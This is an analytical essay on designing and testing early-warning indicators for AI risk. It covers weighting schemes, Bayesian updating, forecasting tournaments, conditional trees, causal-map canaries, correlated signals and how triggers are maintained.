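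With equal weights, the composite is +0.5, so disruption seems to have increased. If unemployment gets three quarters of the weight, the composite is −0.25, and disruption seems to have decreased. The composite becomes negative when unemployment gets more than two thirds of the weight.

The scale also affects how much each indicator counts, but less visibly than the weights do. If the designers took 150,000 jobs as a typical monthly change in payroll growth, payrolls would score only +1, and the composite would change sign at a weight of one half. Someone could therefore change the dashboard's overall result by changing the scale, while leaving the published weights the same.

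Weights matter even more when a score sets off a response. Suppose a finance ministry combined the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's twelve series into one score, counting the seven with no evidence of an AI takeoff as zero, the three with mild evidence as half and the two with strong evidence as one. Equal weights would give a score of 29 out of 100. If the ministry thought the two series with strong evidence were the most important and gave them half the total weight, the score would be 58. A trigger set at 50 would go off only with the second set of weights, even though the data are the same.

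There has been no AI takeoff or wave of AI unemployment, so forecasters cannot choose weights the usual way, by finding those that best predicted past events. Equal weights at least avoid tuning the score to get a desired answer, but good readings can still offset bad ones, as they did for Tunisia in the Fragile States Index. The ministry could instead publish all twelve readings and show how the score changes under several reasonable sets of weights. If the score is above 50 under some sets and below 50 under others, officials would know that the alarm depends on a judgement about which series matter.

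## Testing AI indicators when no catastrophe has occurred

Forecasters usually learn from past events which indicators to use and how to weight them. The four-variable model of political instability, for example, drew on 117 onsets. There has never been an AI catastrophe, so no indicator, however sensible, can be a validated predictor of one.

### The number nobody can measure

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years. It watches an indicator that would fire 40 per cent of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 10 per cent of the time if not, so the indicator's likelihood ratio is 4. The odds of a catastrophe start at 5 to 95. If the indicator fires, they rise to 20 to 95, a probability of about 17 per cent.

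The agency can estimate the 10 per cent false-alarm rate by recording how often the indicator fires in ordinary periods, though it has to wait five years to learn whether a period was ordinary. But it can't estimate the 40 per cent chance that the indicator fires before a catastrophe without past catastrophes. If that chance is really only 10 per cent, a warning should leave the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, a warning should raise the probability to about 30 per cent.

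The starting figure of 5 per cent is also a guess. Even if the risk had been 26 per cent a year, there would be about a one in 20 chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so a short record without one rules out very little. The risk also changes as AI systems change.

### What the lack of cases means for the length of a list

Supporters of short lists can argue that the agency can count the false alarms an untested indicator causes but can't measure its benefit. Without data to identify bad indicators, the agency can only guard against them by arguing carefully about each one, which is easier with five indicators than with fifty.

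Supporters of long lists can reply that nobody can show an indicator to be useless either, so cutting 50 indicators to 5 means guessing which 45 to discard. Some of that loss would be permanent. If a serious but limited AI disaster happens in 2028, researchers can test only the indicators that somebody was recording in 2027.

A third view is that the lack of cases undermines the arguments for both few and many indicators. No indicator has been validated as a predictor of catastrophe, so a list restricted to validated predictors would be empty. Covering every route to catastrophe requires knowing the routes, and nobody has observed one that ended in catastrophe.

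The point about records is the most convincing of these, but it only justifies collecting many indicators, not letting all of them trigger a response. An agency has to rely on substitute tests to choose which ones should, because no catastrophe has occurred to test them against.

### Testing on smaller events

Researchers can instead test indicators on smaller events that do happen. They choose a type of event, record the candidate indicators beforehand, and check which ones improve forecasts of events that were not used to select the indicators. Attacks on newly discovered software flaws are well suited to this because dozens occur every month.

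Researchers could also test indicators against changes in a company's own risk ratings. In a survey around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people whether OpenAI would raise its ratings for four dangers that year. Epoch AI's analysis *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be checked.

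A common way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The three median forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but a regulator that collected similar ratings from every large developer would soon have more.

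However, these ratings depend on a company's judgement, and a higher rating is not itself a harm. The forecasters' biggest mistake was to doubt that AI would give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. Some also thought OpenAI would have reasons not to report an increase. An indicator that predicted the ratings well might be measuring the company's willingness to publish bad news.

More generally, small and large events may have different causes. For example, someone who had tested the task force's measure of conflict in neighbouring countries only on civil wars would have badly misjudged its value for coups. Similarly, an indicator that predicts AI-enabled fraud may not help predict loss of control over AI systems. A small disaster can even make a large one less likely, if people fix the weakness it exposed.

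### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people predict the answers to questions that will soon have clear answers, and the organisers score the predictions. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach over the next four years on several benchmarks, including MATH (competition maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). The forecasters badly underestimated the first year's progress. By July 2022 the best MATH score was 50.3 per cent, compared with a forecast of 12.7.

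Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023. His own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were good. The true MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range, and the MMLU score at the 66th. The forecasters he originally commissioned did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was far above the range they thought likely, even though they had about a month longer to decide.

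A larger tournament in 2022 also suggests that AI was unusually hard for generalists to forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records on short-term questions, did about equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3 and 7.2 per cent to the results that occurred on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, while experts gave 21.4 and 25 per cent.

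Benchmark forecasts had improved by 2025. The table shows some of the median forecasts for the end of that year from the AI Digest survey, which had 421 participants.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
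| Cybench, hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were much better at predicting most test scores than at predicting revenue or public concern. This is a problem for warning systems, which have to anticipate effects on the world. Their largest error on a percentage-scored benchmark was for hacking, where they underestimated AI even though half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

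Tournaments mainly test forecasters, so they help an agency decide whom to ask. They can also show whether people can predict an indicator's next value, which would give the agency earlier warning. To test the indicator itself, organisers could show its readings to a random half of the participants and see whether that half made better forecasts of outcomes such as next year's serious incidents.

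Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to catastrophes. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores but poorly calibrated on vague questions about the distant future. They still recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because those at least produce a record.

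AI can change a lot in even two years. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete. By early March, the forecast already looked too cautious. Survey organisers can respond by asking questions more often. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new yearly survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answers new questions in waves and sometimes answers old ones again.

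People can also check the early predictions of a scenario that ends badly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes automated AI research leading to a surge in capabilities and severe dangers. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, close to the predicted $18 billion. This is some evidence for the scenario's account of commercial growth, but little evidence for its ending, because revenue could easily have grown as fast in a future with no catastrophe.

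### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* give estimates of how much possible nearer-term events would change the probability of a distant outcome. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, most with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers then chose 13 for closer study, including two popular ones from forecasting platforms.

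Participants then spent about 20 minutes on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

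The ranking within the list is much less reliable. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. Nearly nine tenths of its score came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The screening was also unreliable. The researchers added a question picked at random from the bottom half, and experts ranked it second among those for 2030, though only four answered it.

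Conditional trees measure what would change people's minds, so an indicator can score highly even if it has no connection with catastrophe. The estimates can also be unstable. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between surveys. Others initially gave inconsistent answers, for example by rating extinction together with some other event as more likely than extinction alone.

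McCaslin and colleagues have put the four most informative questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them. They also suggest surveying the original participants again once the 2030 questions have answers. That would show whether people changed their minds as they had predicted, but not whether those changes were justified.

### Canaries from causal maps

Unlike a survey of probabilities, *Artificial Canaries* gives a reason to expect an indicator to come before an event. Cremer and Whittlestone propose asking experts which milestones AI would have to reach before the event, then drawing arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A *canary* is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that progress has to pass through.

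In one illustration, people who run online political campaigns explain what stops them from manipulating more voters. They might answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the abilities a more convincing bot would need, and a regulator would watch the ones that most others depend on.

The second illustration uses interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked compared with an average adult. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and tentatively chose three canaries. One was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which they thought would help AI keep learning and revise old interpretations.

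Two people could easily disagree about whether a current AI model has flexible memory, so this canary needs a precise test before it can be used as an indicator. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones. If they split one later ability into three, the milestone that leads to them gains two arrows without becoming any more important. Cremer and Whittlestone expect the maps to need revision, and worry that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

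A canary gives no useful lead time if the later milestones follow almost immediately. The maps also mostly predict what AI will be able to do, so an agency would need other evidence about whether anyone will be harmed. But researchers can test the method sooner than they can test predictions of catastrophe. They could publish a map now, specify a test for each milestone, and check in two years whether AI reached the milestones in the predicted order.

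### When a second indicator repeats the first

None of these substitutes solves the problem of overlap between indicators. In the agency's example, one warning raised the probability of catastrophe from 5 to 17 per cent. A second indicator with the same likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to about 46 per cent, but only if the two indicators were independent both when a catastrophe was coming and when it was not.

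Now suppose that the second indicator copies the first 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because both rely on the same news reports, and otherwise varies independently. Once the first has fired, the second fires 94 per cent of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 91 per cent of the time if not. The second warning's likelihood ratio is therefore 94/91, or about 1.03.

| How often the second indicator copies the first | Probability of catastrophe after both fire |
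|---|---|
| Never | 46% |
| Half the time | 21% |
| 90% of the time | 18% |
| Always | 17% |

An agency that treated the near-copy as independent would put the probability of a catastrophe at nearly 50 per cent, when the correct figure was 18 per cent. Disagreement between the two indicators would be more informative than agreement. If the first fired and the near-copy did not, the probability would fall to about 12 per cent.

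McCaslin and colleagues reduced the problem of overlapping signs by asking seven superforecasters about every combination of four leading signs. On average, their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. An earlier survey asked about each sign separately, and multiplying its four average increases gives a factor of about 1,400. Applied to that survey's starting estimate of 0.25 per cent, this factor would give an impossible probability of 350 per cent. The gap between the surveys doesn't measure the overlap exactly, because their starting estimates differed and such increases are not likelihood ratios, but it does show why an agency can't add a sign to its list and multiply the risk by that sign's separate increase.

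### Watching many indicators and acting on few

In a two-level design, an agency records many indicators but lets only some of them trigger a response. It might record 50 and use five as triggers. The rate of false alarms then depends only on those five, however many others the agency records. Recording the other 45 gives researchers the data they will need to test those indicators.

The proposal by Sarma and colleagues comes close to this, with a few explicit triggers for reassessing plans instead of automatic trip wires. They also want governments to follow many signals, including privately held tests and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them.

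They also suggest that job losses and changes in pay can trigger help for workers. But a government may need years to pass laws and set up retraining programmes, so it has to do this work before the trigger is met.

Parts of the design are already in use. For example, company safety frameworks combine a few thresholds with a wider range of evidence. But no government or company appears to have published a full version with rules for moving indicators between the two lists.

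Without such rules, the design has the same weakness as Israel's warning system in 1973, when a few conditions outweighed all the other signs. A danger that shows up only on the watched list will not trigger a response until somebody promotes the right indicator. If signs of a danger appear three months ahead and the responsible board meets every six months, the board will meet too late half the time. It therefore needs a way to meet early, such as a rule letting any member call a review when several unrelated indicators change.

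The board also needs a standard of evidence, because if it tested all 45 indicators, a few worthless ones could pass by chance. One reasonable rule would be to promote an indicator only if it predicts smaller events that happen after the board names it as a candidate. The board should also ask whether those events share a cause with the larger danger, and how much the indicator adds to the existing triggers.

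Some dangers have not yet caused even small harms, so no indicator of them could pass a test based on past harms. The board would then have to rely on expert judgement, perhaps from a conditional tree or a causal map. It could let such an indicator trigger an inspection or an extra test, but require stronger evidence before letting it trigger any action where a mistake would have serious consequences.

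Deciding who should sit on the board is harder. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but also point out that AI companies hold much of the best evidence about automated research, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how much code they write. A company may not want to share those figures if its competitors don't. An independent board would therefore need either a legal right to the data or an agreement that covers all the large developers.

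### Keeping the indicators working

Every trigger should have an expiry date, because even a tested indicator can stop working, as the four-variable model's decline after 2004 showed. Someone would then have to produce recent evidence that the trigger still works before the board renews it. Without an expiry date, a trigger may stay in place for years because nobody has checked it.

Saturated tests need replacing most urgently. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on MMLU in 2020, when the test was new, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. A trigger set at 80 per cent would now fire for almost every leading model, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a yearly review might examine one only once or twice while it is still useful.

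Testers should introduce a replacement test before the old one stops being useful. If they run both on the same models for a while, they can work out which score on the new test corresponds to the trigger score on the old one. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping several kinds of test that lose their usefulness at different speeds, including some with new questions every month and others with questions that developers never see.

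The board also has to set fixed scoring rules and keep old readings. Steinhardt's forecasts for the MATH benchmark excluded calculators, and the best qualifying score in June 2023 was 69.6 per cent. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3 per cent. A trigger at 80 per cent would have fired only if the rules had allowed models to run code. Published scores can also be revised. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld result for 2025 as 66.3 per cent, then raised it to 72.6, so a trigger at 70 would have fired only after the correction.

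Finally, each trigger needs a spare data source, because a company can suddenly end a series that others rely on, as OpenAI did when it stopped rating persuasion. If four triggers have one source each, and every source has a 3 per cent chance of ending each year, the chance that all four still have a source after ten years is about 30 per cent. Adding one spare for each trigger raises that to about 75 per cent. This assumes that sources end independently, so a spare should come from a different organisation, since one company could easily stop publishing two figures on the same day.
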